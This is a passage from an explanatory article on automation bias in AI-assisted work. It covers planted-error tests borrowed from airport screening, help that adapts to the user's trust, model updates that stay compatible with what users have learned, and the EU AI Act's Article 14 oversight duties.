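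Planted errors could similarly make AI users doubt every suggestion. Airport records could not reveal this problem because they show how many planted weapons screeners find but not how many harmless bags they wrongly suspect. A hospital should therefore also plant correct suggestions that look doubtful, reveal those too, and measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### From airports to AI advice

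In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), clinicians recommend training with simulations that include intentionally wrong AI advice. They also recommend that doctors make an independent assessment first and pause when the AI contradicts what they see at the bedside. The review did not test the training, which would involve simulated patients rather than errors planted in daily work. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions in an experiment, but they did so to measure automation bias, not to maintain good habits on the job.

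The same design could work in other fields. A software company could plant a known bug in AI-written code and see whether the reviewer approves it. A social media company could give moderators an old post with a wrong AI verdict. The planted errors should be mistakes that the AI version in use actually made, because invented ones may look different.

Airports have had trouble making their tests look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images of bags with and without planted items. In about one image in six, the planted item looked artificial, for example because it lay at an odd angle to the other things in the tray. Such misalignment made items slightly easier to find. The researchers estimate that without it, screeners at the airport studied would miss 12.8% of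 planted items instead of 11.7%.

Like a practice set, planted errors make the AI look less accurate than it is. Suppose a hospital adds 20 planted errors to every 1,000 real suggestions. If 5% of the real suggestions are wrong, users will see errors 6.9% of the time. If a later version is wrong only 0.5% of the time, they will see errors 2.5% of the time, about five times the true rate. Telling users the real error rate therefore becomes more important as the AI improves.

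### Safeguards for planted tests

Users should agree to planted tests before they start, though they don't need to know when each one will come. Airport screeners know that the software monitors them. Chen and Howe also told their volunteers about the planted cases, reasoning that a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists.

A planted error must not affect a real case. A false suggestion about an old X-ray is safer than one about a patient who is waiting for treatment, and the hospital must keep the user's answer out of the medical record. A software company should plant bugs only in a copy of the code that it will never release.

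The system should reveal the test as soon as the user responds, whether or not the user caught the error. Otherwise, users who caught it will count it against the AI, and those who missed it will learn nothing. The system's messages should also avoid implying that real suggestions are always correct. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who learn that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a user who questions a real suggestion and reads "this was not a test" could conclude that the AI was right.

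Employers should also limit how they use individual scores. EU rules prescribe extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. With only a few dozen tests per person, an employer would often be penalising people for bad luck. Users who fear a penalty have a reason to reject anything that looks like a test, which would increase under-reliance. Offering users help after they miss several errors is less risky than penalising them.

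### Adjusting help to the user's current trust

Another approach is to change what the AI shows as the user's trust rises and falls. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The trust rating that participants gave after each case, from 0 to 10, determined what they saw with the next suggestion:

- Below 5, a short explanation of why the suggestion might be right
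- From 5 to 8, the suggestion and the AI's confidence only
- Above 8, one or two reasons why the suggestion might be wrong

The researchers first tested each kind of explanation separately with simulated assistants. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing the same explanations regardless of trust helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made doctors' decisions less accurate.

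The researchers then tested both kinds together on science questions, using a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. The figures cover moments of low or high trust when the user and the model disagreed.

| | No adjustment | Help adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
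| Under-reliance plus over-reliance, at both kinds of moment | 83.5% | 68.2% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a rough measure of discrimination: the gap between how often people switched to right suggestions and how often they switched to wrong ones. That gap grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so people seem to have become better at choosing which suggestions to follow. However, the comparison is weakened because the help could itself change people's trust, so the moments of low or high trust in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people.

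When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer also reduced inappropriate reliance. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the suggestion did not help. The message was misleading, since the AI did no extra reasoning.

The method would be hard to use at work, where few people want to rate their trust after every case or get immediate feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust automatically from past interactions. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none of the methods detected moments of low or high trust well. A system that guessed wrongly might give a trusting user even more reasons to agree. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the user.

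Planted tests could provide a better signal, because they show what users do rather than how they feel. An assistant might show reasons for doubt to someone who has recently accepted several planted errors, and supporting evidence to someone who has rejected several correct suggestions. Srinivasan and Thomason say that designers should tell users if an assistant is modelling their trust, and warn against using such a model to manipulate them.

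### When an update breaks what users have learned

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make its users' decisions worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience of the system. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates.

Suppose the old fracture software was wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and 30 of those 50 showed metal implants. A new version is wrong on only 30 images. It fixes most of the errors on images with implants and all of the others, but it now fails on 25 of the 100 images of children, none of which show implants.

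| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 925 | 25, all of children |
| Old version wrong | 45, including 25 with implants | 5, all with implants |

A user who rechecks every image with an implant and catches every error among them would have missed 20 of the old version's errors but will miss 25 of the new version's, even though the software's accuracy has risen from 95% to 97%.

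Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors when developers retrain a model. In simplified form, the training process then minimises

ordinary errors + λ × new errors

where a new error is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A larger λ makes the update more compatible but can cost accuracy. That may be worth paying. A version that was wrong on 40 images, 30 with implants and 10 others that the old version also got wrong, would be only 96% accurate. But the user who rechecks implants would miss just ten of its errors.

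An update can also make a system worse for some users while improving it overall, as *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) points out. In the paper's example, a radiographer who works only with children would be worse off after an update that helps most of the hospital.

When an update does change the pattern of errors, users don't need to repeat all their training. A trainer can run both versions on the same solved cases, which the developer must not have used to train either version, and look for patterns in the 70 cases where the result changed. In the example, users need to learn to recheck images of children and to stop giving special attention to implants, where the error rate has fallen from 24% to 4%. Their practice should include a few images of children that the new version gets right, so that they don't start rejecting every suggestion about a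 child. The hospital should then replace the old planted errors with new ones.

Release notes are a weak substitute for this practice. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles because the controls on their Autosteer feature might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update with more alerts and checks. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers got a written summary they could skip, with no training or certification. Four months after the recall, the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

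### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software used to select job applicants, to address automation bias. Under Article 14 of the consolidated EU AI Act, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and to stay alert to automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

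The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending regulation postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Making users aware of automation bias is a low standard, since most students in the 2008 Berlin experiment who had only a warning still overlooked the first fault their aid missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. A provider can supply a warning and labelled examples of errors, but only the employer can give staff time to check suggestions and monitor whether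 they keep doing so.
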